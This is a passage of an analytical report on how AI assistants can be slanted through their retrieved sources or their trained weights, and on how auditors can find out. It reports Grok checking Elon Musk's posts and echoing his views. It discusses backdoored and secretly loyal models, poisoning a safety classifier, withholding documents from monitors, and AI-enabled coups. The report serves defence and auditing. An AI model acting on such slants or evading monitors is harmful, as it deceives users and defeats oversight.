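The same article describes a more revealing answer. Asked whom it supported in New York's mayoral election, Grok studied the polls and then checked Musk's posts, where it found nothing recent about the election. It still warned that a candidate's plan for a higher minimum wage might conflict with "Elon's vision". Grok had found no election posts that could have prompted this, so it brought Musk's outlook to the question itself. "The sources said so" would therefore have been a poor excuse, though the case for intent was no stronger than before.

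xAI could have tested its own explanation by running the same weights with a prompt that gave the model another name and another maker. If the searches for Musk had stopped, that would have supported the idea that Grok was acting on its knowledge of who built it. It still wouldn't show whether anyone had trained the model to treat that knowledge as a reason to agree with Musk.

### Russia's Pravda sites and data voids

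The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the sites to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), published by NewsGuard in March, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* in October, found that only 5% of answers supported such claims and attributed these answers more to data voids than to manipulation.

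| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways: neutrally, as if true, and in a form meant to produce misinformation | 13 yes-or-no questions: 5 adapted from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on obscure claims |
| Answers | 450 | 416, with each question put to each chatbot eight times |
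| What counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The chatbots linked to Pravda sites at fairly similar rates in the two tests but repeated the false claim at very different rates. Differences in the prompts and scoring probably explain much of that gap. NewsGuard designed a third of its prompts to elicit misinformation, which ordinary users seldom try to do. It also asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes the ban happened, and six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and none of the 32 answers they collected linked to a Pravda site.

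Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of lumping together claims that chatbots repeated and claims that they flagged as disinformation. This is only partly fair. In its published method, NewsGuard counted an answer as a debunk if it refuted the claim or called it misinformation. But it counted an answer as a failure if it repeated the claim and merely urged caution, and those answers can leave readers with quite different impressions.

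Both groups asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. In NewsGuard's test, four of ten chatbots repeated the claim and cited Pravda sites. In the later test, only Grok-2 linked to Pravda, in six of its eight answers. NewsGuard had publicly debunked the story in the meantime, which may have left no void to exploit, or the companies may have reacted to the bad publicity.

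The evidence for data voids is weaker than a sample of 416 answers suggests. All 34 Pravda links came from five of the 52 possible combinations of question and chatbot, and Microsoft's Copilot produced 28 of them. Eight Pravda links from asking Copilot the same question eight times are not eight independent findings. The three questions on widely debunked claims never led to a Pravda link, as the data void explanation predicts, but neither did two of the five obscure ones. Alyukov and colleagues judged how obscure a claim was from its coverage in established media, and did not measure how many credible pages each chatbot could have retrieved.

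In both tests, chatbots often endorsed false claims without linking to Pravda. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 14 of the 21 answers that Alyukov and colleagues counted as failures, and it never linked to a Pravda site. In NewsGuard's test, about 151 answers repeated a false claim and 56 answers linked to the network, including some that debunked the claim, so at least 95 of the failures had no Pravda link. The chatbots may have read Pravda pages without citing them, found the same stories elsewhere, learned them in training or made a mistake.

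Press coverage confused retrieval with training. Meduza ran the headline *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*, although its article quoted NewsGuard's claim that the network had infiltrated "retrieved data". NewsGuard's report discusses both, but in one of its examples a chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before the report came out. A developer could hardly have trained a model on that article and released it in so short a time, so the chatbot must have retrieved it. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, so their test can't separate the effects of retrieval from those of training.

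Data voids may explain why chatbots retrieve Pravda pages, but not why somebody published them, and a publisher can fill a void on purpose. An article in Lawfare argues that some failures come from chatbots picking up false stories that have spread widely, and others from deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems.

NewsGuard's evidence of the network's purpose is mostly circumstantial. By one estimate the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month. Viginum found that the network deliberately tried to rank highly in search results. John Mark Dougan, an American who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But NewsGuard does not show that Dougan runs the network, so his boast is better evidence of his own aims than of the network's.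 A site with so few readers may also be a failed propaganda project. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

They also argue that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda sites translate nearly everything. This is reasonable, but automated translation is cheap, and a network that republishes everything will still fill some voids. They accept that they can't rule out deliberate targeting.

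Neither side suggests that the chatbot companies wanted Russian propaganda in their answers, and a data void is a plausible excuse for most of them. An investigator can check the excuse by running the assistant's query on several ordinary search engines. If they return plenty of credible coverage and the assistant used none of it, a lack of good sources doesn't explain the answer, though a filter or ranking rule might.

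### How far citations and records can prove intent

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much each kind of evidence can contribute. Suppose that 1% of operators deliberately slant their sources. Suppose also that an auditor finds slanted citations in 90% of deliberate cases and in 10% of innocent ones, where the slant comes from something like a supplier's ranking. Bayes' rule gives the odds of intent after the auditor sees the citations:

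new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if deliberate) / (chance of the evidence if innocent)

The odds that an operator slanted its sources deliberately start at 1 to 99. Slanted citations multiply those odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which gives 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. Among 10,000 operators, for example, 100 slant their sources deliberately, and 90 of those have slanted citations. Of the 9,900 innocent operators, 990 also have slanted citations. An auditor who picks one of these 1,080 operators at random will usually pick an innocent one.

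Suppose the auditor finds a configuration record that favours one side, such as a dated list that blocks newspapers critical of one party and nothing else. If such records turn up in 50% of deliberate cases and 0.1% of innocent ones, finding one multiplies the odds of intent by 500. Of the 90 deliberate operators, 45 have such a record, compared with about one of the 990 innocent ones, so the probability of intent is about 98%.

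That result depends heavily on the 0.1%. An innocent operator might block a group of newspapers because of a copyright dispute, or copy someone else's list of unreliable sites without noticing that it leans one way. Innocent operators with slanted citations are also more likely than other innocent operators to have such a list, since the list may be what slanted the citations. The table starts from the 8% and varies the assumptions about the record.

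| What the auditor finds | Chance if deliberate | Chance if innocent | Probability of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-sided record, rare among innocent operators | 50% | 0.1% | 98% |
| A one-sided record, fairly common among innocent operators | 50% | 5% | 48% |
| No such record, where deliberate operators leave one half the time | 50% | 99.9% | 4% |
| No such record, where complete logs would reveal 95% of deliberate cases | 5% | 99.9% | 0.5% |

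An honest operator benefits from keeping complete logs, because a search that finds nothing suspicious in them nearly removes suspicion, while the same search of patchy logs only halves it.

More slanted answers from the same assistant would add much less evidence than the formula seems to imply. Multiplying the odds by 9 for each of three slanted answers would give a probability of 88%, but that treats the answers as independent. If a supplier's index happens to favour industry associations, all three answers will be slanted for the same innocent reason.

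Even a result of 98% means only that someone with access to the settings probably meant to slant the answers. That person could be an executive, a junior employee or an intruder. Identifying whoever was behind it takes further evidence, such as records of who requested and approved the change.

### Records that retrieval can leave

Although slanting the sources leaves no trace in training, the software that fetches documents usually produces records of its own.

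The prompt history is the easiest record to read. After the reports about Grok 4, xAI posted its prompt changes on GitHub, a site that stores each revision of a file. One change told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and Willison noticed that xAI later added the words "even when asked" to an instruction. A history this detailed can show exactly when a prompt changed. But xAI's public version has had gaps, and it covers only the text of the prompts.

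An operator that deletes its list of permitted or blocked sites may not erase every copy. If it rents a model and sends the list with its search requests, the company that provides the search tool receives the list and may log it.

Changes in ranking can leave extensive records at a large company. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) records the questioning of Pandu Nayak, a senior Google search engineer, in the government's antitrust case. Lawyers asked him about Google's 2017 change to Navboost, a system that uses people's past clicks to help rank pages. They could still show him a document describing the experiments behind the change, including one in which evaluators compared old and new results side by side. Nayak said that he would not have approved the change without adequate experiments. A small operator that reorders results in its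 own software might leave only an edited line of code.

Nayak also said that Navboost kept data on queries and clicks for 13 months, down from 18 before 2017. When asked how long Google as a whole would keep a record of a search, he thought it might well retain anonymised data, but said he was not an expert on log storage. Such logs could help an investigator date a change in what people clicked on, but would be less useful for showing what a particular person saw.

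A regulator can order a company to keep records it might otherwise delete. Armangau's (2025) *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms* reports that in January 2025 the Commission asked X for documents on how its algorithms recommend posts and told it to preserve records of changes to them throughout the year. EUbusiness' *EU expands probe into X under Digital Services Act* adds that the order covered internal documents on future changes to the algorithms' design and functioning. In January 2026 the Commission extended the order to all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*.

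Sexualised images prompted that extension, not slanted sources, but an order to keep everything about Grok should also protect any records of its search instructions that existed at the time. The Commission opened a formal investigation later that month, described in the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The investigation was still open on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, noted that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. Such assessments could have given investigators a yearly account of the risks that X saw in Grok. Without them, investigators have to rely on documents that X wrote for its own use.

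### Results that vanish unless somebody records them

Epstein, whose experiments on search rankings came up earlier, has long argued that the most important evidence disappears. In *America's Digital Shield*, Epstein (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that search results, search suggestions and recommended videos influence people and then vanish, "leaving no paper trail". He concluded that somebody has to record them as they appear. Because companies personalise what they show, the recordings have to come from real people's computers.

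He and his colleagues have built such a system. In 2022 it collected more than 2.5 million items from 2,742 voters in ten swing states, and by late 2023 it covered more than 13,000 voters in all 50 states. Epstein's 2024 testimony, also titled *America's Digital Shield*, put the total at more than 90 million items from over 14,500 voters.

The argument for recording is sound, though Nayak's testimony shows that the company can still have data from results the public can no longer see. An operator also can't exclude a panel of real users as easily as it can exclude new accounts, but a slant aimed at one small town may miss every panel member.

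Epstein claims much more than recordings can establish. He told the senators that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016 and could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in 2024. These claims are disputed. To support them, he would have to show that the effects found in controlled experiments also occur in real elections, and to show intent he would need evidence of what Google's staff meant to do.

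One of Epstein's examples is closer to the evidence an investigator would want. He says the political bias in Google's search results stopped the same day three senators sent its chief executive a letter about his findings, and that his monitors recorded the change. That timing suggests the company could control the slant, which the slant alone would not suggest. But search results also shift with the news, and a single change could be a coincidence.

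Users of AI assistants can record quite a lot without a panel. Willison shared a link to his Grok conversation, including the searches and their results, and posted copies of the prompt, so other people could examine the behaviour after xAI changed the instructions. Most saved answers, however, contain only the citations, and somebody may later edit or delete the cited pages.

### Biased weights and "the data said so"

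A developer accused of putting a bias into a model's weights can also blame the sources, by saying that the model learned from public text that leaned that way. This is often true, and it may explain why DeepSeek used Kremlin terms in Russian.

The excuse that "the sources said so" is much more plausible for some implants than for others. A model could easily have learned from the web to be a little kinder to one party on every subject, but it almost certainly didn't learn there to praise one politician only when an odd phrase appears. Once an investigator finds that trigger, it is strong evidence of intent by itself. Slanted sources rarely provide such strong evidence without a record of the settings.

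Developers also choose their training data, and those choices can leave records. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, says its developers filtered out sites on blacklists of known disinformation sources and domains sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic, and cited NewsGuard's finding among their reasons. Readers can see this policy and dispute it, including any who consider it a slant of its own. A developer that keeps records like these can't plausibly claim that it simply took the data as it came. That claim is still available to a developer with no records, but an investigator may be harder to convince.

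An operator that rents a model will find slanted sources harder to explain away than biased weights. It can blame the developer for a bias in the weights, usually correctly, but it is responsible for its own list of blocked newspapers. A company such as xAI, which trains the model and runs the assistant, has to answer for both.

An operator that blames its sources becomes harder to contradict over time, unless somebody saved the search results or the settings when the search was run. Investigators can retest saved weights years later, but they can't repeat last year's web search, because the pages, the index and the ranking have all changed.

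## Which actors would prefer slanted sources

An actor deciding where to hide a slant must consider what it can access, whether it wants to change people's opinions or an AI system's actions, how long the effect must last, how precisely it must control the effect, and what it would lose if caught. A government ministry and a mattress company would answer these questions very differently.

### The attackers that Banerjee and Aarne expect

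Banerjee and Aarne compare four kinds of attacker. Their comparison concerns tampering with the model itself, mainly through its training data.

| Attacker | Motive | Access | Consequences if caught | Likelihood of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-state | Geopolitical competition, intelligence, sabotage | Hacking, recruited insiders, compromised suppliers | Diplomatic costs, possible sanctions | Highest |
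| Insider | Ideology, foreign recruitment, personal grievance | Training data and infrastructure | Criminal prosecution | Moderate |
| AI system with goals of its own | Goals that emerged in training | Training data and infrastructure | Retraining or shutdown | Probably not yet capable |
| Terrorist group | Political agenda, military advantage | Public training data | Military retaliation, prosecution | Moderate, with less chance of success |

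They expect few attackers to be motivated by money, because tampering with a model is difficult and pays poorly compared with ransomware or stealing the weights. They describe one profitable scheme, in which an attacker makes a model too optimistic about certain shares and buys them before investors act on its advice. But the attacker couldn't predict how far traders would follow the model, would have to time the purchases to match the attack, and might attract regulators' attention.

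Much of this reasoning depends on how hard it is to alter a model. Slanting sources takes far less skill and access, so companies with something to sell become likely actors. Terrorist groups that want military equipment to malfunction become less prominent, because a slanted web page won't cause that. The table also puts executives in the same row as junior staff and has no row for a government that can give an operator orders, so executives and such governments need separate treatment here.

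### Company leaders

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a few people could use AI much more capable than the systems of 2025 to seize control of a state. They consider leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to try. Such a person might want personal power, want to advance an ideology, or believe that leaving power in other hands would end in catastrophe. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how common these people are, but they think the most plausible ones begin by wanting much more moderate power. Someone at that stage might settle for an assistant whose answers help a friendly candidate.

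Suppose the head of a company that runs an assistant wants to help a candidate in an election four weeks away. Slanting the assistant's sources would suit this purpose well, because the head already has authority over the settings, needs only to change voters' opinions, and can drop the slant after the vote. Retraining would be slower and would leave altered weights behind.

Getting caught would also be less damaging. Banerjee and Aarne point out that news networks and social media companies already enforce a political line through editorial policies, which blurs the boundary between editorial standards and enforced loyalty. A leader caught with a one-sided list of sources could call it an editorial policy, but could not convincingly say the same about a backdoor.

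A leader with longer-term ambitions would have to alter the weights. Davidson and colleagues describe a chief executive who directs AI systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models then build the same loyalty into their successors, until loyal systems are working inside the military. Developers increasingly train new models on text that older ones wrote, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass on its loyalty through that text. The slant from a list of permitted sites could reach a later model only if the developer trained that model on the slanted answers, and even then the model would learn some opinions but no loyalty to the leader.

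Executives are especially well placed to use either method because they can override many security controls, explain unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal reviews that might expose them. Their choice therefore depends more on their goals than on their access.

The closest public example of a politically connected operator with one-sided sources is Truth Social, the social network owned by Donald Trump's media company. In August 2025 it launched a search tool built on Perplexity, an AI search engine. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) compared the tool's answers to seven questions with those from the public version of Perplexity. Fox News was the most common or the only source in all seven of Truth Social's answers, and the other sources were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. The public version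 drew on a wider range of sources, including Wikipedia, NPR and Politico, and shared none with Truth Social's.

Perplexity told Axios that Truth Social would have been responsible for any limit on sources. Truth Social had not mentioned a limit when it announced the tool, and its parent company, which was suing Axios for defamation at the time, did not reply to questions. So although the tool's one-sided sources are well documented, the reason for them is unclear.

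The answers themselves were mostly similar. That may be because most of the questions, such as whether Trump lost the 2020 election, had settled answers. Questions about tax or immigration policy would have been a better test. Still, the example should worry a leader who expects a source list to change the answers much, because anyone could see the slant in the citations and it seems to have changed the text very little.

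### Lone employees

Employees can steer the assistant in different ways depending on their jobs. Someone who maintains a domain list or a system prompt can change what the assistant reads, while someone who prepares post-training data can poison the model. Banerjee and Aarne note that junior researchers and engineers often work directly with the data and weights, and that their actions attract less notice than an executive's.

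An employee who expects to stay and wants to soften a few answers for a while has good reason to edit the assistant's settings. If xAI's account is right, the employee who told Grok to ignore certain sources about Musk and Trump edited them in this way. But the next colleague to read the settings can delete the edit, and an employee who is about to leave or fears dismissal couldn't restore it after losing access.

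An implant in the weights keeps working after its maker has left the company, so a foreign intelligence service that has spent years recruiting an insider would probably want one. It also suits someone with a grievance who wants to do damage, for instance by making a coding model write insecure software. One person could plausibly add the few hundred training examples that a crude, constant slant requires, but hardly the tens of thousands that a selective loyalty seems to need.

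The law may deter slanting an assistant's sources less than altering its weights. In the United States, the Economic Espionage Act clearly covers employees who act for a foreign government. Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in other cases, but know of no court that has tested it on employees who subvert a model using access they were entitled to. An employee who adds some newspapers to a blocked list seems more likely to lose a job than to go to prison, and could claim it was a mistake.

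### Governments and public bodies

A government with power over an operator can get its sources slanted without hacking anything, by passing a law, threatening to revoke its licence or making a private request. Public orders to remove sources already exist, such as the EU's ban on RT and Sputnik. A secret order would work the same way, and it would suit a government that wants to shape opinion at home. The operator can apply it in one country, change it as the news changes, and describe it as a measure against disinformation if it comes out.

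Any of the operator's staff could leak the order, and so could a foreign parent company with a reputation to protect. In a democracy, a leak could force a minister out of office. An authoritarian government would have less to fear from its own public and might see little point in hiding the order.

Davidson and colleagues also describe AI systems that are openly loyal to a head of state. Such systems could replace civil servants and help with surveillance, censorship and propaganda. These tasks involve actions as well as opinions, so the ruler would need models that obey regardless of which documents they retrieve. A ruler who expects to lose office has another reason to prefer altering the weights. A new government can immediately cancel an order about sources, but it may not know that its inherited models contain an implant.

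A public body that runs its own assistant, such as a tax office or health service, usually rents a model and connects it to a collection of its own documents. Staff who wanted to slant the answers could alter the collection or the system prompt, but they would rarely have any influence over training. The simplest method would be to leave a document out. If a benefits office omits its guide to appeals, for example, claimants may never learn that they can appeal. Slanted sources can therefore change what people do even though the model takes no action itself.

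Such an omission would look innocent, because people expect a public body's assistant to rely on official material, and somebody may have forgotten to upload the guide. In some countries, freedom of information laws and official auditors make discovery more damaging. Davidson and colleagues propose, among other safeguards, that governments adopt a rule that their AI must not serve partisan interests. This would at least make a deliberate omission harder to defend as policy.

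### Search suppliers

A search supplier's ranking affects many assistants at once, and few users know which supplier theirs relies on. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report by the American think tank FDD, cites reporting that Claude's web searches appear to run on Brave, an independent search engine. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner, for its article *Israel funds front websites*, that Claude relies on outside infrastructure to search the web and that results can therefore vary. It also said it reviews cases where users receive low-quality sources.

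A supplier that wanted to favour a cause could do so only through its ranking of sources, unless it also trained models. The effect would last only until operators switched to a competitor.

A search supplier that slanted its index would also risk its whole business, because operators pay for relevant results. The slant would probably appear in its ordinary search engine too, where journalists and rivals could see it. The supplier could avoid this by ranking pages separately for AI customers, but its staff would then have to maintain two rankings and explain why. A supplier seems more likely to slant results on a government's orders or at a customer's request than on its own initiative. Perplexity lets customers choose their own sources and said in January 2025 that this had been one of their most common requests.

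### Foreign propagandists

The best-documented case of a state paying to influence chatbots through their sources involves Israel, which in August 2025 hired a consultancy run by Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager. According to the Washington Examiner, the contract calls for websites that will "deliver [generative pre-trained transformer] framing results on GPT conversations". The firm set up at least 11 sites with names such as Justorium and Fact Signal. Parscale confirmed that they were meant to influence search engines and chatbots, but denied that this was a foreign influence campaign.

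News reports put the contract at $46.5 million, but it also covers conventional publicity, so the total is a poor guide to what Israel spent on chatbots. In a June 2026 filing with the US Justice Department, the firm, Clock Tower X (2026), listed seven monthly payments of $4.5 million from April to October, all for "Digital Advertising".

Reports of the campaign's success conflict. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the sites. An investigation by the news outlet Drop Site, excerpted in the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), found the opposite, and disinformation experts who reviewed its analysis agreed that the campaign was working. Parscale's team also claimed success, but it gave no data and has an interest in telling its client that the money was well spent. There is no doubt about the campaign's intention,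 but the size of its effect remains unclear.

Discovery would do this campaign very little harm, because Israel's contractor has already disclosed it. American law requires people who do political work for foreign governments to register and publish their contracts, and each site carries a notice that it operates on Israel's behalf. But an assistant can repeat a site's argument and leave out the notice, so the person reading the answer isn't told that Israel is behind it. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* reports that some chatbots often cited the sites without mentioning the campaign.

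The same article describes a second Israeli project, the Hanover Institute, which was created by the marketing firm Piro and published more than 100 unsigned reports within days of its launch in August 2026. The aim of influencing AI is an inference here, because Piro's agreement doesn't mention it and its co-founder Daniel Rosenberg says the work puts accurate, sourced facts on the public record. The inference is reasonable because 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found that the site contains a file meant to help language models read it, and that Piro advertises a service for shaping how chatbots describe a brand. But some of the reports contradict claims by Israel's prime minister, so the institute doesn't simply repeat the government's positions.

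The open web attracts foreign campaigns mainly because it is fast. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published on 2 November, links the video to Russia and reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft had repeated falsehoods from it. An implant in a model's weights could not have spread that story before the vote.

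Control is much poorer. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but posts on other topics mostly failed. An invented concept is a perfect data void, unlike a well-covered subject such as NATO.

An outsider who publishes web pages can influence both an assistant's sources and its weights, because developers collect training text from the same web. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

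DFRLab's researchers concluded that the success of such pages in influencing a model varies greatly and often depends on chance. They gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of a 2023 RT article about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. The model could not reproduce anything from another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of the campaign's sites. The researchers could not run a useful test on the Pravda network because most of its articles are newer than the model's training data.

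A model that can complete a memorised article also doesn't necessarily believe it or repeat it to users. Propaganda in the weights probably lasts less well than DFRLab suggests. DFRLab argues that an operator can block a slanted site instantly but can remove propaganda from the weights only through a full and expensive retraining. In the larger models of the computational propaganda study, however, ordinary assistant training removed most of the effect. Still, a campaign that has already paid for the pages gets any influence on later models at no extra cost.

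Russia's intent is harder to establish. Miller reports that 98% of the audited pages in the Foundation to Battle Injustice's network set no limit on how much text AI crawlers could take, and treats this as part of a deliberate design. The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* objects that the Demos researchers asked leading questions and had not shown that Russia built the sites for AI models, because fake sites and fake supporters are as old as the web. The objection has some merit, since any publisher who wants search traffic has reason to admit crawlers, and nobody has produced a Russian contract as explicit as Israel's.

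A state with a capable intelligence service can also try to alter the weights, and here Banerjee and Aarne are probably right to rank nation-states first. Such a state might want American software to contain security holes, which it couldn't achieve by publishing web pages about politics. But hacking an AI company would be a strange way to make Americans doubt a candidate, because the state could face sanctions or retaliation if investigators traced the hack, whereas publishing a website usually brings neither. The same government could sensibly use both methods for different purposes.

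### Firms that promote content to AI systems

Companies now pay to have AI assistants mention them. This business, called generative engine optimisation (GEO), grew out of the trade of getting websites to rank highly in search results. Miller counts more than 50 GEO companies and cites an estimate that the market was worth $1.01 billion in 2025 and will exceed $17 billion by 2034. That forecast may well be wrong, but many companies are interested. Axios' *Nobody owns GEO* (2026) reports a survey of 1,115 communications professionals, 73% of whom called GEO at least somewhat important to their strategy. The survey also found that 29% had nobody in charge of it, which suggests that many organisations are still at an early stage.

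Paying to influence AI answers is inexpensive. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*, Chinese shopping sites openly sell tools for this at roughly $520 to $4,765 for three months. A company that makes $20 on each sale would recover the cost of the cheapest subscription after 26 extra sales and the most expensive after 239. One provider claims more than 200 clients and guarantees a place in the top three on any AI platform. Nobody outside those platforms can honestly guarantee that, but the customers evidently think the service is worth trying.

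Banerjee and Aarne's reasons for thinking financially motivated actors unlikely, high technical difficulty and low returns, don't hold for slanting sources. A company can publish flattering pages with little difficulty and profit through ordinary sales. Their view still looks right for altering weights. A mattress company can't be confident of getting its material into a developer's training data, won't wait a year for the next model, and could face ruin if it paid an insider to help.

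Market manipulation is an intermediate case. Web pages can affect an assistant's answers within days, so a fraudster could time trades to match false reports about a share more easily than if the reports had to pass through training. But the fraudster still wouldn't know how many investors would act on the answers, and regulators look for unusual trading. The scheme would also be much like older frauds that spread rumours on internet forums.

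Most GEO is done openly. A company that improves its own website is advertising, and readers can see whose site it is. The sponsor becomes a hidden principal when the material appears to come from someone else. Hannah Perry of Demos told Nilsson-Julien that the industry edits content on user forums and reference sites such as Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. A company caught doing this secretly might have its posts removed and lose some customers, and in some countries it might be fined for misleading consumers. These penalties are mild compared with the prosecution an insider could face for poisoning a model.

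Political actors, including governments, can buy the industry's skills instead of training their own specialists. Miller told Nilsson-Julien that the Demos report accuses GEO companies only of developing methods that hostile actors could easily adopt, not of conducting information warfare for states. Piro already has both commercial and political customers. It offers on its website to improve how AI describes a client's brand, and 404 Media found invoices for $900,000 and $100,000 for its work on Israel's behalf.

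### Each actor's likely method

In the table, "documented" means contracts, admissions or published tests show the actor using the method. "Inferred" means the preference follows from the actor's access and aims.

| Actor | Likely method | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leader trying to influence an election | Source lists or system prompt | Quick to change and defensible as editorial policy | Inferred; Truth Social's narrow sources are documented, but their purpose is not |
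| Company leader seeking lasting power | Weights | Later models can inherit the loyalty, and it can affect actions | Inferred |
| Employee with a short-term aim | Source lists or system prompt | Needs little skill and can pass for a mistake | Documented once, if xAI's account is true |
| Employee who is leaving or wants sabotage | Weights | The effect continues after access ends | Inferred |
| Government with power over an operator | Sources for opinion at home; weights for systems that must obey it | An order can cover one country and change with the news | Public blocking orders documented; secret ones inferred |
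| Public body with its own assistant | Stored collection or system prompt | It seldom has access to the weights | Inferred |
| Search supplier | Ranking | It controls nothing else | Inferred |
| Foreign propagandist | Web pages, some of which may enter training data | Cheap, fast and usually low-risk | Documented for Clock Tower X; inferred for the Hanover Institute and Russia's Pravda network |
| Foreign intelligence service planning sabotage | Weights | Slanted pages would not produce the harmful action | Inferred |
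| Commercial promoter | Web pages | Low cost, quick returns and mild penalties | Documented |

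## What auditors should check first

A company can pass an audit of its model's weights in March and then limit the assistant to a slanted list of sites in April. The audit would still be accurate about the weights, but the assistant's answers would now favor one side. Regularly checking the weights against a signed copy, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend, would not reveal the list either.

Auditors have limited time, and in most cases they should check the assistant's sources before its weights. Checking sources takes less work, and the evidence about them disappears sooner.

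### What the usual defences would find

In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues review four defences as ways to catch a disloyal model. The last column of the table gives the likely result of each if the model has no secret loyalty and only its sources are slanted.

| Defence | What it examines | What it would find |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of training data | The text the model learns from | Nothing |
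| Interpretability | Whether the model's internal workings give one actor special weight | Nothing |
| Behavioural tests | Answers on matters that affect a suspected principal, compared with similar cases | The slant, if testers use the finished assistant while the source rule applies to them |
| Monitoring in use | The model's outputs and actions as they happen | The slant, if the monitor also receives the retrieved documents and has others to compare them with |

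Two of the four could therefore catch slanted sources, but only if someone adapts them. Behavioural tests often take place before release. An Anthropic spokesperson told the conservative outlet The Daily Signal that the company tests for bias "before every model launch" (*AI Claims Political Neutrality*). Anthropic has also published an automated method for measuring political bias (Fortune, 2025), and anyone could rerun such a method later. But a test that ends at launch can't catch a rule that an operator adds six months later, and an operator that rents Claude can add one without telling Anthropic.

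The reliability of monitoring a deployed assistant depends on who controls the monitor. Kwon and colleagues cite research in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to put a backdoor into a safety classifier, a program that screens a model's inputs and outputs. An operator slanting its own sources could more simply withhold the retrieved documents from the monitor.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, while secret ones need technical solutions. Slanted sources don't fit this division well, because the slant is secret but the best evidence of it is often an ordinary, dated settings file. Auditors need a contract, a court order or a cooperative employee to get that file, and no new technique will replace those.

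### Is a broad political bias the least worrying kind?

Banerjee and Aarne consider a constant political bias the least worrying implant because repeated questions reveal it. This is a reason for auditors to put slanted sources lower on the list. They think the main obstacle is institutional, since governments lack the staff, tests and purchasing rules to audit well. Some tests already exist, including one from the US State Department that checks for Chinese Communist Party narratives.

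Auditors can detect a constant slant whether it comes from the weights or the sources. If an assistant never retrieves anything in favour of carbon limits, its answers will lean against them for every user, every day, and an auditor who asked fifty questions would notice.

Repeating the same questions works much less well if the operator slants the sources only on certain days or for certain users. As the earlier sampling calculation showed, an auditor can then ask the questions hundreds of times and never get a slanted answer.

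The ranking is also about how easy a bias is to detect, which is different from how much damage it does. Banerjee and Aarne themselves say that a widely used biased model could be quite harmful.

People disagree about what counts as neutral, so official tests of bias can become political disputes. Auditors can avoid part of this problem by comparing an assistant's answers with its own answers on other days.

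### Dated records of prompts and sources

Auditors should first request a dated history of the system prompt and of every rule about sources. It can reveal a slant that the operator switched off before they arrived, and one person can read it fairly quickly. The request should cover lists of permitted and blocked sites, the search supplier, ranking settings, the users each rule applied to, and who requested and approved each change.

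Auditors should also request commercial agreements. The newsletter Anchor Change points out that contracts with publishers, scraping policies and licences for live data increasingly determine what people see when they ask civic questions, although companies seldom make these arrangements with elections in mind. An assistant might constantly cite one newspaper because it is the only one its operator has licensed.

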